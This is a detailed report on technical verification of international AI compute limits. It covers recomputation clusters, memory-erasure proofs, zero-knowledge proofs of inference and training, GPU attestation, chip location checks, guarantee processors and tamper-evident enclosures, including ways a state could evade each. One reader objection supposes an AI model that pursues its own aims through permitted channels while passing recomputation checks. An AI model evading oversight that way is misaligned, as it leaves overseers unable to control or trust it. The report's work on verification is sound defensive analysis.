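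Cankaya replaces the single mutually trusted cluster with at least three small ones. The state, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters sit in the state's own data centre, cut off from other networks, and receive the same data. Each re-runs the job, and a verdict is released only if they agree. The fast AI chips inside them can be untrustworthy, because a small, simple processor controls them. It gives the chips a job's inputs but not the output the state claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just copy the expected answer.

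If the state does not produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. Each disagreement leaks a bit of information, so a dishonest verifier could cause disagreements on purpose. The two sides would therefore also have to agree in advance on how many faults to accept.

Some information might bypass the taps, for instance as radio signals or ripples in the power supply. Cankaya thinks that defenders can hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not stop them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending one training update for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years. That limit is good enough for the data centre but not for the clusters, where the verifier's own processors handle the state's secrets and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

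Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. The design has not yet been built. One missing part is a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic and has no software to attack. The most advanced version of this device so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch.

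### What readers objected to

Cankaya also posted the draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* online to invite corrections, and received several serious ones. One reader argued that exact re-running would require all software in a data centre to behave predictably forever, and that a single update could break this. The reader said both honest and dishonest developers would then move their work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already the norm for inference, citing his own tests. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training.

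Training is harder to re-run because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a step takes 10,000 chips 6.2 seconds. A cluster of 128 similar chips could repeat it in about eight minutes if it had a copy of the model saved just before that step. But a full save of a large model can take up terabytes, so developers save only occasionally. If the last save was 1,000 steps earlier, the cluster would need 5.6 days. Taps for training must also handle far heavier traffic between chips, unless one perimeter encloses the whole training cluster. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

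Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and audits of finished models until training checks are ready. For the limit of 10²⁶ operations, this would help show that chips declared as serving customers were not training a model, but it would not confirm how much computation a declared training run used.

Another objection is that false alarms could hide cheating. Some rules depend on what a model is used for, and Cankaya proposes that AI "inspector agents" in the clusters judge this. Readers doubted that these judgements would be reliable. A state could keep its violations within the normal range of false alarms, and the verifier would learn to ignore them. Cankaya's draft acknowledges that a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray, and it leaves the procedure for investigating to be decided politically. This problem would fully affect an agreement that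 banned certain uses, but a plain compute limit would largely avoid it because it requires little judgement about purpose.

Cankaya answered that when training is spread over several data centres, each site could be treated separately, with the verifier sampling the fibre links between them unpredictably. He expects very large single sites to make this case less important. A reader pointed out that the design fails if a state has data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the problem more political than technical, but gave no design for solving it. Another comment raised the possibility of an AI model that pursues its own aims through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the hashes and its work would re-run perfectly, because recomputation confirms only that a job ran as recorded, not that it was harmless.

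### Looking for work that nobody reported

A perfect match also doesn't show what else the chips were doing. In Scher and Thiergart's example, inference uses 20 per cent of a chip's capacity, which leaves a lot of room for a second job. Cankaya proposes comparing the memory and arithmetic that the re-run jobs needed with what the hardware could have provided. This would show how much spare capacity there was, but not whether anyone used it.

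Analog sensors, such as power meters, could help answer that. Re-running makes their readings more informative because the cluster can measure the same job's power use under controlled conditions. If the fractions Kimpson and colleagues found applied to the 100,000 H100s, the deceptive schedule would hide enough work to reach the limit in 56 days. Under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running, an illicit run would take about 13 months. Power sensors would therefore slow a cheat considerably but could not enforce the limit by themselves.

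Readings of a chip's power, temperature, clock speed and memory may also help with verification. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from the AI model Claude. It used these readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. A state that controls the chips could falsify their readings, so the verifier would need its own sensors. The analog sensors in Cankaya's design are instead meant to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds that might carry data past the taps.

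Hidden work also has to store its progress, and a verifier can try to leave no room for it. In a proof of memory erasure, the verifier fills all the memory of a group of chips with random data, which can't be compressed. It then requests randomly chosen pieces and times the responses. To keep a hidden model, a state would have to discard some of the random data, so it could not return those pieces.

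The sampling formula also applies here. Suppose the state keeps 80 gigabytes for a hidden model in a group of chips with 10 terabytes of memory. The chance that any one question covers a missing piece is then 0.8 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 500 questions does is 98 per cent.

The state could cheat by storing the missing data on another server and fetching it when the verifier asks. Timing should expose this, because reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Cankaya estimates that the delay would be about ten times the normal variation on a carefully tuned connection, but he knows of no demonstration of telling two servers apart this way over a network. Cutting the cables to other servers during the test would be a simpler safeguard.

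Erasure interrupts normal work. Cankaya expects that erasing a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and erasing its solid-state drives would take hours. The drives may also contain spare capacity that the verifier cannot overwrite, and researchers have not yet established how much data a state could hide there.

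## Are cryptographic proofs of training and inference usable yet?

Recomputation depends on a cluster that both sides trust, and nobody has built one. A zero-knowledge proof would make the cluster unnecessary. The state runs a model on its own chips and sends the verifier the answer with a proof file. The verifier checks the file on an ordinary computer and learns that the answer came from a particular model, but nothing else about that model's weights. As of November 2026, researchers can produce these proofs for short requests to a very large model, though this takes a lot of computation, and nobody has produced one for a frontier training run.

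### A proof with two weights

Suppose a model has two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies the first number in an input by 3 and the second by 5, then adds the results, so the input (2, 4) gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26.

The state first commits to its weights. One common method, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public points on a curve, G and H. Anyone can add these points together or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. The state picks a random number to hide each weight, say 7 and 1 (real ones are enormous), and publishes

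C₁ = 3G + 7H and C₂ = 5G + 1H.

The verifier then sends the input (2, 4). The state replies with the answer, 26, and the same combination of its random numbers, 2 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 18. The verifier calculates 2C₁ + 4C₂ and checks that it equals 26G + 18H. To pass off 27 as the answer, the state would have to replace 18 with a number that still balanced the equation, and finding one is infeasible. Weights of 1 and 6, or 5 and 4, would also give 26, so the verifier can't tell which pair the state has.

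The verifier now knows that the committed weights turn (2, 4) into 26. It doesn't know how the state arrived at those weights, or whether the state ran a second model on another chip a minute later, because neither affects the equation.

Real models need more complex methods because they have billions of weights and some of their steps are not simple sums. Many proof systems encode each layer of the calculation as a polynomial and compare the two sides of a claim at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false claim almost always fails.

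This argument works for exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain that if the verifier tolerates small errors, a dishonest prover can shrink a large error a little in each round of the proof until the verifier accepts it. They give what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier use rounded arithmetic, but these are theorems rather than a tested product. Most working systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers and proving that version.

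### The parts that already work

The simpler tools, such as hashes and signatures, are mature. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptography already supports verification systems spanning the whole internet. A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since.

A Merkle tree lets the state reveal a file one block at a time. It hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 800 million one-kilobyte blocks. To show that a block belongs to the committed model, the state would need to send only 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

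An agreement could use all of these today. They stop a state from changing its records later, but they can't show that the records were true.

### The largest models so far

The largest inference proof with detailed public measurements comes from FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

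The Israeli start-up Attestable wants governments to be able to prove to one another how they run AI, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. zkLLM is a research system from 2024 that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a benchmark.

| System and model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
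|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 mebibytes | 0.2–0.6 seconds |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 110 tokens per second | 18.8 megabytes | 17 seconds |

Attestable and FlashProve each used a single H100 to make their proofs. The Attestable figures deserve less confidence because, as of August 2026, outsiders could neither repeat the measurements nor examine the security argument. Attestable also calls its results "alpha" and does not name its proof system, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a critical reading of the company's claims. The problem with the zkLLM row is that, according to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkLLM covers only some components of inference.

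Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so others can test it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The release includes a fast proof checker and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match, so a state relying on the system would have to check that itself.

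FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which a state might also consider secret. Someone who timed the proofs might also learn something about the weights.

FlashProve's most awkward limit for an agreement is that it proves a whole-number version of the model that never chooses tokens at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. A state would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version, or the verifier would have to tolerate differences, which would reopen some of the room for hidden data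 that Token-DiFR leaves.

Making a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with standard software, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. At the lower ratio, proving all the work done by the example site's 100,000 H100s would require another 7.2 million H100s, over a third of the world's frontier AI chips.

### How far away is a frontier training run?

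Training is harder to prove because each step also calculates how to change the weights, and a long run has millions of steps. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves complete training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Each proof is only 1.63 megabytes and takes 0.13 seconds to check.

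At 6.2 seconds per step, the eight-month run on 10,000 chips from the running example has about 3.2 million steps. Kaizen would take 90 years to prove that many steps of VGG-11. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many weights, so if proving time grew in proportion, the proof would take 3.6 million years. Even if 3.6 million machines shared the work, it would take a year.

An estimate based on Kaizen may overstate how long proofs take. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes another system, zkDL, that uses GPUs and proves an update to a network of about the same size in under a second. Applying the same scaling to zkDL would give around 4,000 years. But zkDL's updates used batches of only 64 examples, and a frontier training step processes vastly more data. This figure therefore understates the gap, and no reasonable choice of system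 closes it.

Researchers have got further with fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model. One popular method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, so there is much less to prove. VeriLoRA proves one training step of this kind for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving a step with the smallest set of extra weights in 16.8 seconds, and combining 10,000 step proofs into one certificate in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. At 16.8 seconds per step, one prover could cover a complete 10,000-step fine-tuning run in about two days, but such a run uses far too little compute to matter for a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

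### Proving one result at a time

An agreement would not need a proof of everything, and the most practical early use is probably to prove a single evaluation result. zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model performs on a test, although its name stands for a proof of training. The auditor first fixes what to measure, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test questions only after that. The auditor never sees the weights.

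Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof covering 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes. At 131 seconds per question, a single A100 would need about 15 days for a test of 10,000 questions. The time estimates are sums of separate measurements of the model's components on synthetic data, so a complete proof could take longer. The verifier also could not safely reuse the questions, since the state could prepare its next model for them.

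Another early use is to check that the model a state serves is the one inspectors tested. Suppose the example site answers 100 million requests a day and has to prove 10,000 of them, chosen at random after it has committed to its replies. At FlashProve's overhead, this would add less than 1 per cent to the site's computing. The verifier would receive 188 gigabytes of proofs a day, which two ordinary servers could check. If the state had used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, the sample would contain about 100 of those requests. The state would still have to serve the whole-number model and keep requests short.

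Sampling might also make proofs of training practical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving random steps rather than the whole run. The developer commits to its design, data and starting weights in advance, and publishes hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. When the auditor picks a step, the developer re-runs it and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually perform and keep the model's architecture secret.

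They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's, whereas existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000, according to an estimate they cite from Baker and colleagues. However, the 2 to 10 per cent excludes the cost of making the proofs. Most of it is the cost of forcing chips to give identical results every time, which was estimated from tests on eight H100s with a model of 7 billion weights. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

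Storage would limit when the auditor could ask for a proof. The plan keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes but cover only about ten minutes of training at 6.2 seconds per step. Keeping every step of the example run would take 2.6 million terabytes. For older steps, the developer would have to replay the run from a saved copy. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for frontier models. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, so no single method yet covers both the training and the use of the same model.

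### Will the cost keep falling?

There is good reason to expect proofs of inference to get faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove an inference by the small model GPT-2, while an earlier system took 3,601 seconds on identical hardware. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, although the hardware may have differed.

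Researchers also have obvious improvements left to make. In zkLLMPoT, softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities, takes up 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for the smaller models, so a better method for it could more than halve the total. The estimated cost also grew much more slowly than model size, rising 8.3-fold between a model with 125 million weights and one 104 times larger.

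Many of the dramatic comparisons involve different models and machines, and noze warns that such ratios do not measure progress. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes even the newer systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary model serving. Still, overheads have fallen fast enough that a sampled proof of inference looks like an engineering problem, though a full proof of frontier training does not yet.

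*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tests a check that takes less computation than a full proof. The prover commits to every intermediate value, then reveals those on a random path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12. But the guarantee is weaker, and the verifier sees the weights along the path, which a state guarding its model might not accept.

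### What a free proof would still miss

Even if proofs required no extra computation and the example state proved every job it declared, the verifier would know only the minimum amount of work the state had done, not the maximum. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can perform 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If the proofs account for 3 × 10²⁴, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁴ may be idle capacity or secret training, which would reach the limit in about 76 days. To narrow that gap, the verifier has to count the chips and measure what they do. For chips at a secret site, the verifier can't even calculate the gap, because it doesn't know their total capacity.

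A cryptographic proof shows only that certain committed numbers satisfy a certain equation. It cannot show that no other training took place, because that is a claim about every chip in the country, and a faster proof system would not change this. For the same reason, a proof by itself doesn't show where or when a calculation ran, so a state could do its declared work on hidden chips and use the declared chips for something else.

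Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept a version of this point. A developer that supplies all the commitments could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. Their design therefore needs network taps between servers, preferably owned by the auditor. The taps cannot see traffic between chips inside the same server. The design also has to match the recorded traffic to the numbers in the proof, which the researchers call the central open engineering problem.

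## Can AI chips be trusted to report on themselves?

AI chips process every instruction and number in a job, including the traffic inside a server, which network taps miss. If chips kept records that a rival state could trust, a verifier would need to infer much less from outside. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any verification layer.

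The basic tool is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. Nvidia already sells chips that do this, mainly so that cloud customers can check a rented machine before sending it secret data. Under a treaty, verifiers would use the same statements to check on the machine's owner.

### From a fused key to a verdict

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's published driver code, its patents and the messages between components to reconstruct how attestation works on an H100. Attestation takes five steps, and most of them require trust in Nvidia.

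1. During manufacture, the factory burns a different secret key into each chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The verifier has to trust that neither Nvidia nor the manufacturer kept a copy of the secret.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Each piece then helps to check the next, a process called secure boot. On some boards, a controller made by Microchip also checks the first piece. The verifier has to trust Nvidia not to sign a second, dishonest version, even if its government orders it to.
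3. The chip hashes its firmware and mixes the result with its secret to derive a second key. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different key. The verifier has to trust the code that takes these measurements, and most of it is closed.
4. The chip uses the second key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
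5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with reference values, which also come from Nvidia.

Confidential computing depends on the server's processor as well as its GPU. A confidential job starts in a protected part of the server's memory, which an Intel or AMD processor encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote verifier checks the processor's report together with the GPU's, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. A Chinese verifier would therefore rely on at least two American companies to certify that an American data centre was complying.

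A valid report shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware, but not what the chip then computed. The protected software has to log that. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at startup, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

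The owner can avoid all this by running other software on the same chips. The chips would then produce no log, so the verifier needs a complete list of chips and an explanation for each one without a log. If 1 per cent of the example site's 100,000 H100s were out for repair at any time, 1,000 chips would produce no log, as many as a power meter with a 1 per cent error could miss. A gap of that size would be tolerable at one site but less so at each of ten.

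### What chips offer in late 2026

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At first it protected one GPU at a time. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that to protect several Hopper GPUs, the operator must assign all the GPUs attached to a server to one customer and treat the links between them as private. Work that is mostly arithmetic runs at close to normal speed in this mode, but work that moves a lot of data slows down.

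The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between GPUs. An operator can divide the chips in B300 servers into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. However, the customer gets no signed evidence about the software that manages the switches between the chips, or about the routing tables that direct data. A cloud customer might accept that gap, but it would be much more serious for a verifier who wants to know which chips are working together on one training run.

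Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Nvidia says the system is in full production and claims in its technical description that it provides the first confidential computing environment to cover a whole rack. An Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, covered the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, and a solution for several machines. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 such racks, and the verifier would need consistent evidence from all of them. The new system's protections do not extend to the H100s at the example site.

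An owner could also reinstall old firmware with a known flaw and still pass secure boot, because Nvidia's signature on it remains valid. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence, rollback protection, in which a device accepts only firmware whose version number is above a value held in secure memory. The verifier can also use the H100's report to identify and reject old versions. Neither measure can repair a flaw in the chip's permanent code.

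### How far away can the chip be?

Attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, but signal delay can narrow down its location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this method, which developers have demonstrated on H100s.

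The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes a time *t*, the distance *d* obeys

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 km. Light in optical fibre travels about a third more slowly, which reduces the distance to roughly 100 km, and indirect cables and slow equipment reduce it further. A cautious verifier should still use 150 km, because a state could send the signal by radio.

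The owner can make a chip seem farther from the landmark by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer unless they extract the chip's secret key, which would let another machine close to the landmark reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue.

Such a bound suits export controls. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km and cannot be in mainland China. The bound suits a treaty less well, because a state could move its chips from the declared site to a warehouse 50 km away and still pass a check with a 150 km bound. The landmark would also have to be near the site, which would put it on the inspected state's territory, where the verifier would need to guard it. Location checks could reveal a long-distance move between inspections, but inspectors would still have to count the chips.

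Nvidia already offers a commercial version called Fleet Intelligence. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the software collects power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the readings with credentials built into each GPU, and sends them to Nvidia. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services.

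At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted.

A wider legal requirement was still a proposal in early December. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced AI processors and report suspected diversion. The US semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. However, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored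 the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

### When owner, operator and government cooperate

Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, it assumes that the attacker may control the operating system, watch the connection between CPU and GPU, or physically remove the GPU. It doesn't cover sophisticated attacks on the inside of the chip, because they are difficult and likely to destroy it. Excluding them is reasonable for a cloud company, since the company would lose its customers if it were caught attacking them, and a dishonest employee has limited time and equipment.

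Under a treaty, the developer, the cloud company and the chip's owner may all answer to a government that wants to cheat, so nobody on site would have a reason to complain about a suspicious report. The government also has time, laboratories and chips to spare. Ruining 100 H100s while learning to extract a key would cost it about $3 million in hardware, at the price Scher and colleagues assume.

Each chip has its own key, so a state that stole one key could forge only that chip's reports, which hardly matters when a violation takes thousands of chips. The verifier should worry more about a method that works cheaply on every chip, or a software flaw that makes physical access unnecessary. Researchers have published security flaws in the Intel and AMD features that GPU confidential computing depends on.

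The verifier also knows less than a cloud customer does. The customer chose the software and knows which hash to expect, while the verifier receives the hash of a program that the other state wrote and wants to keep secret. Someone still has to establish what that program does, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem because a state could write its code to obscure its purpose.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that logs backed by confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. For agreements between states, they suggest combining such logs with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence work while better hardware is developed. That seems about right. Today's attestation makes cheating harder for a state, but an agreement that relied on it alone would depend on protection that its makers never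 designed for this purpose.

### A second processor to watch the first

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is designed on the assumption that the owner may attack the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks the work done there.

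The guarantee processor runs the checks and signs the results. It can be much slower than the AI chip it checks. A Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, so Petrie and Aarne estimate that rechecking the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. A small, simple processor is also easier to inspect, and its designers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

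In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through an "interlock", where the guarantee processor can read it, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's reports about itself. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

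Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will communicate, and the guarantee processors exchange keys only with those chips. This matters because matrix multiplication on a single chip looks much the same whatever the cluster is doing.

The enclosure keeps the owner away from the components and the wires between them. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past work, but a promise about future work requires one that disables the chip when someone opens it.

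To check the limit of 10²⁶ operations, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. The processors could combine their counts and release only a signed statement that the total was below the limit. If they also attached the count to the saved weights, a state could not get around the limit by splitting a run in two, because the second run's count would start from the first run's total.

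"Flexible" means that the checks can change. The parties decide in advance who must approve an update, and the processor rejects any other. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that chips could stop working unless they install an approved update every three months. That would help fix flaws quickly, but it would also give whoever approves the updates power over other countries' data centres. The proposal therefore includes a version that only verifies and cannot block anything. Where chips enforce rules, several states would have to approve each change.

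A state could add guarantee processors to existing chips or wait for new chips that include them.

| | Retrofitted network card | Built into new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Between the server and the wider network | On the AI chip or its circuit board |
| Data it can see | Traffic between servers, possibly also the chip's memory | Potentially all data entering and leaving the chip |
| Help needed | A maker of network cards and the data-centre operator | The designer of each AI chip |
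| Existing chips | Covered | Not covered |
| Main weakness | The owner may be able to separate it from the chip | Deep integration makes outside audits harder |

A network card is a promising place to retrofit verification because it already handles traffic between servers, and operators can replace it. Amazon uses its own cards to isolate customers from one another. But traffic between GPUs in the same server, which can be several times as heavy, doesn't pass through the card. The card could read the GPUs' memory instead, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake those readings. Nvidia's current confidential computing also blocks outside devices from reading that memory directly, so a verifier could not combine confidential computing with the card's memory readings until Nvidia changed this.

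Scher and Thiergart think that one type of retrofit could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in versions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. If an agreement had to start soon, only a retrofit would cover the example site, though it would reveal less about each chip than a built-in version.

### Hidden functions in the other side's chips

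Each side has reason to suspect hardware that the other supplies. A state using foreign chips may fear a hidden function that leaks its secrets or lets the supplier shut the chips down. A verifier may fear a deliberate weakness that lets the supplier's own government evade the checks. The first worry is already affecting trade. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia firmly denied that they could.

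Outsiders can do little to settle such suspicions while chip designs remain closed. Gu and colleagues switched on an H100's confidential mode and scanned its control registers from an untrusted computer. Almost all returned zeros, but 1,042 fields returned other values, and Nvidia has not published documentation explaining them. The fields may only be there for routine management, but a rival state would want to know whether that is true.

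Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's full design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could be a starting point. Engineers write a chip's design as code, which software turns into a layout of transistors and wires. Inspectors would have to scan the layout and show that it matches the code, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Even if the layout matched perfectly, inspectors would miss sabotage done through the chemical treatment of the silicon.

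Scanning a chip thoroughly may destroy it, so inspectors could check only a sample. As with missing chips, a sample of 300 would probably expose a supplier that had altered 1 per cent of its chips. If the supplier had altered only 10 chips in 100,000, the chance of catching it would fall to about 3 per cent. Sampling is better at catching large-scale cheating, which needs thousands of altered chips, than espionage, which may need only a few. Destroying 300 H100s would also cost about $9 million, which is another reason to put the checks in a separate, cheaper processor.

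Other proposals reduce the need to trust any particular factory. The guarantee logic could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure should be easier to inspect, and a saboteur could not know in advance exactly how the user would arrange the circuits. Or three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and take a majority vote, though Petrie and Aarne note that using more suppliers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the AI chip.

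The parties could also monitor the production of these parts, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. Each party could then publish its own list of the public keys of the devices it saw being made, and anyone could compare the lists. The parties would not need to rely on one company's root certificate.

The AI chip itself would probably remain closed for much longer. Baker and colleagues treat creating open security designs and getting them into leading chips as separate challenges, and Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep its designs private. An interlock could let the two sides begin by agreeing on a much smaller piece of hardware. A hidden function in the AI chip would then have to get its data past a component that both sides had inspected, or out of the enclosure by another route.

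## Would a tamper-resistant enclosure withstand a state laboratory?

A guarantee processor that both sides have inspected is of little use if the chip's owner can open the enclosure and rewire what is inside. On current evidence, an enclosure probably would not keep out a determined state. Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that state attackers can likely defeat them. They find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost to defeat. For a compute limit, that cost matters more than whether an enclosure can be defeated, because a violation would require tampering with thousands of chips.

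### How an enclosure detects an intruder

Many enclosures have a mesh of fine conductors in their walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance, and cutting through the wall changes the reading. The circuit must run even while the device sits in a crate, so it needs a battery.

A newer kind of cover needs no battery because the device derives its key from the cover itself. Manufacturing gives each mesh slightly different electrical properties. When the device starts, it measures these properties and converts them into a key that unlocks its other secrets. Engineers call such an object a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If someone damages the cover, even with the power off, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key. B-TREPID, an academic design cited in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025),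 is an envelope of this type.

Changes in temperature also affect the measurements, so the device has to correct small errors. Suppose a cover produces 1,000 bits, of which a hot day changes 20 and a drilled hole changes 150. A device that can correct 50 errors recovers the key on the hot day but not after the drilling. But it would also recover the key after a finer intrusion that changed only 40 bits. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this conflict between sensitivity and tolerance as a dilemma.

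Radio sensing is better suited to large boxes with complicated contents. One antenna inside a metal case sends a signal, and another receives it after it has bounced around the interior. The device compares each reading, *H*, with a reference, *H*₀, that its makers recorded in a trusted place. It raises an alarm if

distance(*H*₀, *H*) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. An intruder's tools change the reflections, but so do fans and heat. A low threshold therefore causes false alarms and a high one misses intrusions. A pressure sensor would be simpler, but it needs an airtight enclosure, which rules out cooling with outside air.

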